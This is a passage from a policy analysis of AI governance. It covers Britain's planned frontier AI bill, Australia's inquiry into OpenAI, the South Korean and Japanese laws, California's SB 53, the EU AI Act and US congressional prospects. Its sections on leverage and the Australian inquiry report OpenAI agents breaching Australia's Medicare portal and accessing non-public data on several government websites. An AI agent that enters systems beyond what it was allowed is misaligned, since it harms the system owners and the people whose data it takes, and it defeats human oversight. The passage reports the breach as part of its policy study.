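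*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests that the bill cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. British officials would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and act directly only in an emergency. The bill would cover a developer with no British customers, but officials would still have trouble making that developer pay.

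### What governments can use as leverage

A country's strongest influence over a foreign AI developer is usually its control over access to customers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. But conditions on market access only bind companies that want to sell in that country. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was running an unreleased model, and it could have done the same if OpenAI had sold nothing in Australia.

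Governments can also set conditions in their own contracts without passing a law. They could require prompt notice of incidents, for example, or the right to see test results. But the contracts may be too small to give one government much influence. *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a reported price of £6.75 million for the justice ministry's two-year deal. That is about $4.5 million a year, or 0.02% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its March 2026 rate. Several governments buying together would have more influence. Contracts also can't override foreign law. OpenAI lets British business customers store their data in Britain, but American law enforcement can still demand it under the US CLOUD Act.

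A country can enforce rules on local users and hosts more easily than on developers abroad. A health regulator could forbid hospitals to use a model for diagnosis until an independent evaluator had tested it. Researchers at the University of Oxford estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Britain can regulate all the data centres on its territory, whoever owns them, but a foreign owner or its government could cut Britain off from the capacity it doesn't control.

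Britain can also offer developers AISI's expertise in testing. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a non-binding memorandum from July 2025 in which OpenAI said it might start a technical information-sharing programme with AISI. In return for sharing information, developers get skilled testers and a more credible safety claim. This voluntary arrangement may also depend on Washington. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office said that AISI was evaluating the latest models following work with developers and the US government.

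### Britain's defences and four guardrails

Stronger defences need no foreign company's agreement, and they help against attackers using any model. When Kanishka Narayan announced Britain's new measures on 12 October, he said he wanted it to become one of the hardest countries to attack using AI. The government would:

- extend the pilots that use frontier AI to find flaws in government systems
- consider covering AI risks, including loss of control, under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules
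- plan how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for
- look at how organisations could identify and report near misses

Only the pilots had produced results by then. Narayan also told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, but he had no power to stop them.

The bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under Britain's cybersecurity rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Like Australia's data breach law, the reporting requirement helps only if the victim notices the attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach in the Medicare case might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't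 emailed the agency. The bill doesn't yet cover government services such as those of the Department for Work and Pensions, which went offline after November's attack. Ministers have promised to review whether it should.

Defences take time to build, even after a clear warning. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that Australia's Home Affairs department warned 104 government agencies on 27 May that frontier AI was shortening the time they had to fix weaknesses. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal 22 days later. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so fairly ordinary security work might have prevented it.

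Burnham's four guardrails, announced on 30 November, are about what developers and other governments should do. Some would be much easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Guardrail | What Burnham asks for | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Tests on current models, though these may not hold for stronger ones |
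| Transparency | Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | Compare their reports with evidence from victims and staff |
| Independent assessment | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | See what access the experts received |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | No agreed measure |

Transparency and independent assessment are the easiest to write into an agreement, because several laws and codes already contain versions of them. Human control matters most, but a promise to maintain it gives little assurance while AISI sees no reliable evidence that current techniques will work on much more capable systems.

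### The Australian inquiry

Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI on 6 October, less than two weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach. Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and documents, and either house can fine a company up to A$25,000 for contempt. But a summons is little use against someone who stays in California. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). California's attorney general had a simpler option and subpoenaed OpenAI that same week, ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) reported.

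OpenAI did confirm to the committee that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Kwon apologised and said the company would support mandatory disclosure, because society's representatives should make more of these decisions. Anthropic was also open to such a law. Both companies had good reason to be agreeable. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* noted that they were awaiting clearance for large Australian data centres where they would be the main customers.

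On 10 November, 35 days after the hearing, the government announced mandatory rules for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. Developers would have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules, with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet given a start date or said which companies and models the rules will cover. Ministers expect to introduce the rules to parliament in 2027.

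Criminal law could cover companies that the market condition does not. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police opened no criminal investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. A government review proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. Collecting a fine would be difficult if the company kept no assets in Australia.

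In its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, published shortly before 2 December, the committee makes 46 recommendations. It favours embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Developers that train abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of national AI institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). This is sensible, since Australia can't place evaluators with every developer in California, but it depends on another country's institute getting access.

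In an October letter, the committee had also proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia give early access to those models to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* (2026), relaying ABC News). The government wants companies to train there partly because it expects to gain "access and influence". But its threats to turn them away will be less convincing the more it wants their investment.

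### South Korea's law and Japan's

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act without waiting for an incident. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as an average of a million Korean users a day. Officials can contact the representative, and the company is responsible if the representative breaks the rules.

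Developers of the most powerful systems, defined by a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, monitor for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. They don't need approval before release. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which OpenAI spends in about 17 seconds on the earlier estimate. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company will probably obey to protect its reputation and its relations with the government, but a developer that cared about neither could pay the fine and continue to break the law.

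Japan asks for even less. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan expects companies to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but the law sets no fines. That may be enough for companies that want to stay on good terms with officials, but it leaves Japan few options for dealing with a company that doesn't.

### Would companies leave?

Companies have sometimes withdrawn services rather than accept a national rule. When Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023. Google threatened to remove news from its Canadian search results but agreed that November to pay C$100 million a year. News was presumably worth more to Google than to Meta.

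The risk that a developer will leave therefore depends on how much the rule costs it. A developer that already reports incidents to California can send Australia a copy for very little, so it is unlikely to give up Australian customers to avoid doing so. Delaying a release or changing how it trains a model would cost much more. Companies that stay can also fight rules in court. Meta, TikTok and X are challenging the amount of information that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demands from them.

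A foreign government may also withhold access to models. When the United States restricted Anthropic's strongest models in June, Australian researchers and companies lost access to them, as the Australian Academy of Science complained in its *Submission*. British ministers had treated sovereignty mainly as leverage, meaning that a country needn't own every part of a technology if it controls something others need. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised this approach, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that Britain could lose access “at the whim of its partners”.

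The UK government's Council for Science and Technology recommends keeping access to the best foreign models while building some capability at home, possibly including a publicly governed British model (Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026)). A British model would probably be weaker than the best American ones, but it could keep some public services running if access to foreign models were cut off. Adapting a foreign open-weight model would be cheaper, and Australia's committee wants support for this approach.

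Open-weight models protect a country against losing access to AI because no foreign government can take back the copies, but for the same reason the country can't keep a dangerous model out. Britain could forbid local data centres to host such a model, but this would inconvenience law-abiding users more than criminals with servers elsewhere. Mondaq similarly argues that the emergency "kill switch" Britain rejected could work only with international agreement. On its own, a country can test open models as soon as they appear and use the months before they catch up with closed ones to repair its systems.

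### Do middle-sized countries gain by acting together?

Countries gain most from acting together when they want something expensive. Suppose a safeguard, such as closely monitoring every agent during training, would cost a developer $500 million a year. In this invented example, the developer makes annual profits of $250 million in Japan, $200 million in Britain, $120 million in Canada, $100 million in South Korea and $70 million in Australia. If only one of these countries demanded the safeguard, the developer would save money by leaving that country. If all five demanded it, leaving them would cost $740 million a year, so the developer would comply.

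The coalition is fragile, however. If Japan dropped out, the other four would be worth only $490 million and the demand would fail. Japan might be tempted to leave because it would benefit from safer training either way, and the developer could offer it a data centre as a reward. Countries don't need a coalition to impose cheap duties. Even Australia, acting alone, could impose a reporting duty that costs $5 million.

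Testing is another good reason to cooperate. If institutes in ten countries each took 20 business days to test a new model, one after another, testing would take 200 business days. The countries could avoid this by accepting one another's results, but they would then share the same mistakes. If the one test they relied on missed a fifth of dangerous models, all ten countries would miss those models. A second, fully independent test would reduce the share missed to 4%, so having two institutes test each model would be a fair compromise.

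Governments can already arrange this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. Its members have since renamed it to emphasise measurement and evaluation. In a joint exercise published in 2025, members tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, which an institute working only in English could have missed. Lundie (2025) reported in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* that Australia's new institute would join the network.

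The network can't make developers cooperate, so Australia's plan to rely on it works only if a member with access agrees to share what it finds. Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise would help other countries, especially those without their own testers. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has also called for more international cooperation on testing new models, Cyprus Mail reported.

Middle-sized countries sometimes side with Washington rather than with each other. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

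### The Manchester Compact and Washington

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety under Britain's presidency. The leaders' summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK. AISI's planned standards will be an early topic. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either can block a text, and its declarations aren't binding.

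President Trump is the most obvious obstacle. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, in a post quoted by WSOC-TV. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" at the United Nations. He can also put economic pressure on countries that act independently. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after he broke off trade talks over it.

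For now, the US president's opposition probably rules out a strict, binding agreement that includes the United States. Other countries can still agree on a common form for reporting incidents, share test results or put the same terms in their contracts. American companies might even prefer a single set of foreign rules to several different ones. But a coalition of customer countries is unlikely to slow training inside the United States against the president's wishes.

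Trump will accept some international arrangements. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel could be very useful if, say, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for an attack by the US government.

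The two governments together have jurisdiction over most frontier developers, so even a narrow agreement between them could achieve more than a broad one that excludes them. But so far neither has announced a seat for Australia or Britain, or a commitment to warn a third country when an agent has entered its systems. Britain could use the G20 to ask for such warnings, which both governments would find easier to accept than limits on training.

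The Commons committee wants British ministers to publish their G20 objectives by 18 February 2027, three months after its report. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the objectives should include negotiating priorities, milestones and an assessment of options for a treaty. The committee also insists that talks abroad must not delay safeguards at home.

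## How some reviews became law

A government review can influence a law in five main ways:

- **It supplies a definition.** California's SB 53 defines an AI model in words that closely follow a 2023 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An expert group had helped to write the OECD's first version in 2019.
- **It drafts the text.** The National Security Commission on AI sent Congress clauses that members could put straight into a bill.
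- **It narrows the options.** California's expert group concentrated on disclosure and did not recommend the release ban in the bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed.
- **It gives opponents shared wording.** A year after the veto, Newsom and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, agreed on a law that drew on the group's principles.
- **It leaves a body behind.** When the National Security Commission closed in 2021, its executive director went on to run a private organisation, founded by Eric Schmidt, that kept proposing AI policy.

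When an idea appears in a review and later in a law, legislators may have taken it from the review or may already have wanted it, so it is easy to give the review too much credit.

### California's veto and second attempt

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, include a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

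In the veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But he left room for a second bill by agreeing with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe and writing that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress didn't act.

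The expert group, formally the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), announced that December that it would finish by summer 2025, and it did. The group relied mainly on the International AI Safety Report and companies' own test results to describe the state of the technology. It added histories of the internet, tobacco and energy industries to support its "trust but verify" approach. This was a useful synthesis, but it wasn't really the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for.

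### What changed between March and June

The group received more than 60 submissions on its March draft. Academics, businesses and campaign groups each supplied at least a quarter of them. By the group's own account, the June text differed from the March one in these ways:

- **Evidence of risk.** The group added test results from newer models. In May, for example, Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.
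- **Internal use.** The group gave more attention to models that companies use themselves before releasing them.
- **Transparency.** The group discussed protection for whistleblowers who aren't employees, and the risk that forced disclosure could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
- **Incident reports.** The group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that officials wouldn't drown in minor reports.
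- **Thresholds.** The group strengthened its warning against relying only on training compute.

Consultation doesn't explain every change to the draft. The new test results came from models that companies released after the draft, so the group might have added them even if nobody had commented. Some respondents called compute thresholds necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. The group moved towards the second view rather than choosing a midpoint.

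Other complaints had less effect. Some respondents said AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies had been, but the group kept both cases, with a warning that AI companies' motives might differ. Several wanted precise definitions of terms such as "adverse event", but the final text still left most definitions to legislators.

The group summarised the comments without naming who sent them, so outsiders can trace only those that the commenters published themselves. For example, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) included a submission on liability and insurance. The group's list of changes mentions neither subject.

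### What legislators took from the report

The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, 20 days before the final report came out. The bill then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Wiener expanded it in July to cover published safety plans and incident reports. Newsom signed it on 29 September, 104 days after the final report and exactly a year after the veto.

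The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The table compares the main recommendations with the law. Section numbers beginning with 22757 are in California's Business and Professions Code.

| What the group recommended | Clause in SB 53 | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how the company manages risks, including theft of model weights | 22757.12(a) | Adopted, but companies choose their own standards |
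| Publish results of tests before release, and how rigorous and independent outside tests were | 22757.12(c)(2) | Weakened to summaries and the "extent" of outside involvement |
| Have third parties assess risks | 22757.12(a)(5) | Weakened to an account of the company's approach |
| Protect independent researchers who test models from bans and lawsuits | None | Omitted |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, and people who aren't employees | Labor Code, from section 1107 | Adopted for serious dangers, but contractors omitted |
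| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | 22757.13(a) and (c) | Adopted, and open to any member of the public |
| Start with a narrow definition of an incident, and consider letting officials widen it | 22757.11(d) | Narrow definition adopted, power to widen it omitted |
| Disclose more about how companies obtain training data | None | Omitted, though an earlier state law covers part of this |
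| Track how people use models across the economy | None | Omitted |
| Avoid relying on compute alone or on general measures of company size | 22757.11(i) and (j) | Weakened: most duties depend on both compute and revenue |
| Make thresholds easy to update | 22757.14 | Weakened to yearly recommendations |

Legislators copied several of the group's principles into the law's opening findings, some nearly word for word. The group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The corresponding finding in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists only whistleblower protections and public information sharing.

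This omission matches what happened to the bill. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower clause, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. That last change made the law less useful for learning from near misses, which was part of the reason for having incident reports.

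The recommendation on companies' internal use of their own AI models became law in a weaker form. The group expanded its discussion of the subject in June, and Wiener's bill then required companies to disclose their assessments of the risks. Late amendments kept the duty to assess and manage those risks but made the summaries of the assessments confidential.

In his veto message, Newsom had objected to a bill that covered only the largest models. His expert group then warned against relying on compute alone and against general measures of company size. Legislators still used a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and Newsom signed the result. They acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need another law. Newsom probably cared more about how much a law demanded of companies than about how it selected them, despite his earlier objection.

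### How much credit does California's review deserve?

Much of SB 53 was already in the vetoed SB 1047, including published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, so Wiener didn't need an expert group to suggest them. SB 53 dropped the power to block a dangerous release, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the new board. The review therefore probably influenced what Wiener left out more than what he included.

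A few additions, such as reports from the public, are easier to credit to the group. Bill sponsors such as the Secure AI Project also traced the per-model transparency reports to the group's advice. In a letter printed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they quote a passage from the report for each main part of the bill. Sponsors have an obvious reason to claim the support of the governor's own experts, and the letter partly describes a version of the bill that legislators had already changed. For example, they write that the Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer, but the September amendments removed that power.

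Several other things changed between the veto and the signature. On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which made it less likely that Congress would immediately override California. The EU's code of practice came out nine days later, and companies that signed it had to prepare similar documents anyway. The California Legislature also noted that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. These changes made the second bill less burdensome for companies than the first.

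The two bills also met different political resistance. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet were still listed as opponents in September 2025, so the review didn't win over the whole industry. It may have mattered more to Newsom, who could sign a narrower bill and say that his own experts had supplied the principles.

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before California's final report and without an expert group of its own. A state could therefore pass a frontier AI law without this kind of review. But New York's amended act and the Illinois law both use SB 53's template, and Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors, some of whom worked on the California report, say that SB 53 inspired both laws. California's expert group may therefore have influenced the content of American states'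 AI laws more than their decisions to pass them.

### How the EU's experts shaped the AI Act

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, including academics, campaigners and employees of companies such as Google and IBM. In April 2019, the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

1. human agency and oversight
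2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The guidelines were voluntary. In policy recommendations published that June, the group said regulation should depend on the type and level of risk.

The Commission's white paper of February 2020 turned this advice into an outline for a law. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses, including good training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission presented a full proposal in April 2021. Its explanatory memorandum is unusually direct evidence of the expert group's influence, because it states that the requirements derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out.

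The link is still visible in the finished Act. Article 10 covers data governance, Article 13 transparency, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But for most systems, the Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

The experts also indirectly influenced what the Act bans. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that the "red lines" had been removed from the ethics guidelines under industry pressure. The group's later recommendations called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The 2021 proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities, and part of Metzinger's position eventually became law.

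But the group didn't decide to legislate. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019 while seeking to become Commission president. The Act's risk levels also had other sources. The 2020 white paper essentially divided AI into high-risk and everything else. A German government commission had proposed five levels in October 2019, and the 2021 proposal came closer to that by adding bans at the top and light transparency duties below the high-risk category.

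### The technology that Europe's experts missed

When the expert group defined AI in 2019, it said that all deployed systems were "narrow AI", meaning systems that perform one or a few specific tasks. That was a fair description at the time. The 2021 proposal reflected a similar view, since it sorted systems by their intended purpose. For instance, it classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters.

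A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme. The same model can screen applicants, filter spam or write code, and its developer may not know which use a customer will choose. If the law depends on intended purpose, most of the duties fall on the customer, who can't inspect the model's training or fix its weaknesses.

The Commission had some warning, because OpenAI had offered outside developers access to GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. The expert group's mandate ended that summer, so the group could no longer advise on GPT-3.

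EU governments began to deal with the gap before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed a draft stating that general-purpose systems should not fall under the Act merely because they existed. France reversed this approach in 2022 and proposed duties for providers of these systems. The governments agreed a joint position that included rules for general-purpose systems on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT made those rules far more important.

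The European Parliament added separate duties for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral AI. Negotiators agreed in December on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for those above a compute threshold.

OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials, telling them in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, as Time magazine later revealed. The final Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It is unclear from the outcome alone whether legislators were persuaded by the lobbying or by the common view that a model's risks depend partly on its use.

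Europe's experts can hardly be blamed for failing to predict ChatGPT, but it was a mistake to let their work end while the law was still being written. The final Act partly corrects this by creating a standing scientific panel, whose members can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, including those below the compute threshold.

### A commission that wrote its own clauses

The 2018 defence act that created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) called for a report within six months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018). Congress later extended the deadline, and the commission published its final report in March 2021.

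NSCAI issued recommendations before it finished its review. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) covered six subjects, from research funding to cooperation with allies. One appendix set out the money needed, and another contained draft legislative language. A congressional aide who liked a recommendation could therefore copy a clause instead of drafting one from a general idea.

Timing also helped because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and its armed services committees usually write their versions in spring or summer. Members of Congress had also appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, so the commission was well connected to the people who would read its clauses. It planned to spend the six months after its final report working with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon's AI centre to get proposals into the next act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI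 To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

Some of this advice clearly became law. The defence act for fiscal 2021 authorised a Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology, which the commission had proposed. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* shows that the next year's act required reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Defense Department, including what the department had done about them and how much it had spent. This was a gain because nobody originally had a duty to reply to the commission.

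It is much harder to say how many recommendations became law. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter article that credits Wired magazine, reports that they were included in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. It doesn't explain how they were counted, and the figure can't be right as worded, because Congress enacted fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year. The original count may have covered individual provisions or bills under discussion instead of laws.

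A commission's adoption rate depends heavily on what counts as adoption. Suppose a commission drafts 60 clauses, and Congress enacts 15 unchanged and 15 in weaker form, then funds 12 of those 30. The rate is 25% if only unchanged clauses count, 50% if weakened clauses count too, and 20% if only funded clauses count.

- counting every enacted clause: 30 ÷ 60 = 50%
- counting only unchanged clauses: 15 ÷ 60 = 25%
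- counting only funded clauses: 12 ÷ 60 = 20%

All three figures would be accurate. A credible count for the commission would compare each of its draft clauses with the signed acts and record changes and funding separately. It should start with the 2020 recommendations, because a count that starts with the final report would miss the 2021 defence act.

Even a perfect count wouldn't prove that the commission caused each measure. In the same act, Congress set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data. The commission had recommended such a resource, but so had Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford, who were campaigning for a national research cloud. Members of Congress had also introduced their own bill in June 2020. The commission may have helped get the idea into a bill that was certain to pass.

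### Evidence that would separate the causes

Dated drafts of a bill are the best place to start looking for a review's influence. If a clause first appears after a review and uses its wording, the review probably influenced it. If the sponsor had the same clause in an earlier bill, his persistence explains more than the review does. If a company or trade group asked for a change and legislators then made it, that is evidence of lobbying. For SB 53, a researcher could compare opponents' letters with the September amendments line by line.

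Public opinion is a weaker explanation for California's change of course. In 2024, polls for supporters of SB 1047 already found that most Californians favoured it, while a differently worded poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support. To credit public opinion, a researcher would need to show a clear shift in answers to the same poll question, asked once before the veto and again before the signature.

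Researchers can't tell from the texts alone what a governor would have done without a report. They would need internal memos, meeting records and interviews with Newsom's staff about which version of SB 53 he was willing to sign and when they told Wiener. Interviews years later are less reliable, because people tend to remember their role in a successful law as larger than it was.

Researchers could collect better evidence on reviews that are still under way. For example, before the British government replies to Byrne's committee, researchers could record which powers ministers, companies and opposition parties already support. If a later bill included a power that none of them had backed before the committee recommended it, that would be strong evidence that the committee influenced the bill.

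## Why other recommendations were delayed, dropped or reversed

Ministers who don't follow a review's advice usually have several reasons and tend to give the most respectable one. Comparing countries helps show which ones mattered, because a factor that was absent in one country can't have caused the outcome there.

| Case | What happened | New party in power? | Did time run out? | Main mechanism |
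|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Yes | No | Change of government |
| US House task force, 2024 | Congress passed no general AI law | Yes, in the White House and Senate | Yes | No duty to respond |
| Canada's AI and Data Act, 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 | No | Yes | No parliamentary time, then competitiveness |
| Australia's mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Dropped in December 2025 | No | No | Competitiveness, until an incident |
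| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed in July 2026 | No | No | Competitiveness and late standards |
| Britain's frontier AI law, promised in 2024 | No bill yet | No | Partly | Trade and competitiveness pressure |

Every government in the table heard that strict rules would drive away investment or help a rival country. But California's legislators heard similar warnings from business groups and still passed SB 53, so the argument alone isn't enough to stop a law. It seems to succeed when the proposed rule is expensive, or when nobody who controls the legislative timetable strongly wants the rule.

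### The American order and the House task force

President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. No court had struck the order down, and the change of government explains the reversal almost completely, since a president can easily cancel a predecessor's executive order.

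The repeal was defensible, because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act mainly to secure supplies of goods, and a permanent reporting duty for a peacetime industry belongs in a law of its own. But Trump didn't ask Congress for that law. About 16 months passed before he asked developers for voluntary early access to their models.

The House of Representatives had meanwhile run its own review through a task force that the Speaker and the Democratic leader set up in February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, chaired it, and each party had 12 members. The task force's report of 17 December 2024 made 89 recommendations, mostly for gradual, sector-by-sector changes. That Congress ended 17 days later. Nobody was required to respond, the next Congress had new members and a new Senate majority, and there was a new president.

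Like the task force, the National Security Commission on AI had members from both parties and reported to Congress, but it delivered draft clauses in time for the annual defence bill. The task force mostly recommended that Congress study, support or encourage things, which gave members much less text to copy into bills. So the task force's problem probably wasn't a lack of bipartisan agreement. Congress did pass a law against non-consensual intimate images in May 2025, but senators had introduced that bill six months before the task force's report.

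### Attempts to override state laws

The task force recommended a study of the state and federal rules that already applied to AI. In May 2025, before anyone had finished such a study, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July. Supporters tried again to pass it in the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed.

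Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. New York amended its RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois passed its own law that summer.

The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is one of the clearest cases where failing to act avoided a poor rule. If it had passed in 2025, it would have lasted until 2035, and Congress had no federal safety law ready to replace the state ones. Companies had a fair complaint about conflicting rules, but the ban would have solved it by leaving most of the subject unregulated.

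### Prospects in the new Congress

The Congress elected in November 2026 will be friendlier to AI legislation. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and campaigns for more caution about AI, reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat supported an AI bill and every member voted, the bill would need:

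- 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster
- 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by the president

Wiblin thinks a strong bill could get 60 Senate votes, but not yet the 67 needed to override a veto. He suggests four ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures that both parties already support, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft, or attach AI clauses to bills that the government needs. It could also question nominees for AI posts before confirming them, and make company staff testify under oath about matters such as unpublished safety tests.

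The hearings look like the safest option, because Trump can't veto them and they would produce evidence that later legislators could use. Wiblin says the annual defence bill is hard for a president to veto. Trump vetoed one anyway in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later. That act included the Pentagon steering committee that the National Security Commission on AI had proposed, so AI proposals can become law through the defence bill, though only when the whole bill has very wide support. Opponents of state AI laws can also use the bill, as they tried to in 2025.

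Wiblin says voters want Congress to slow AI development, though he also wants this himself. But by his own account, AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason people voted against Republicans, so members of Congress may feel they were elected to do other things first.

### Canada's bill that ran out of time

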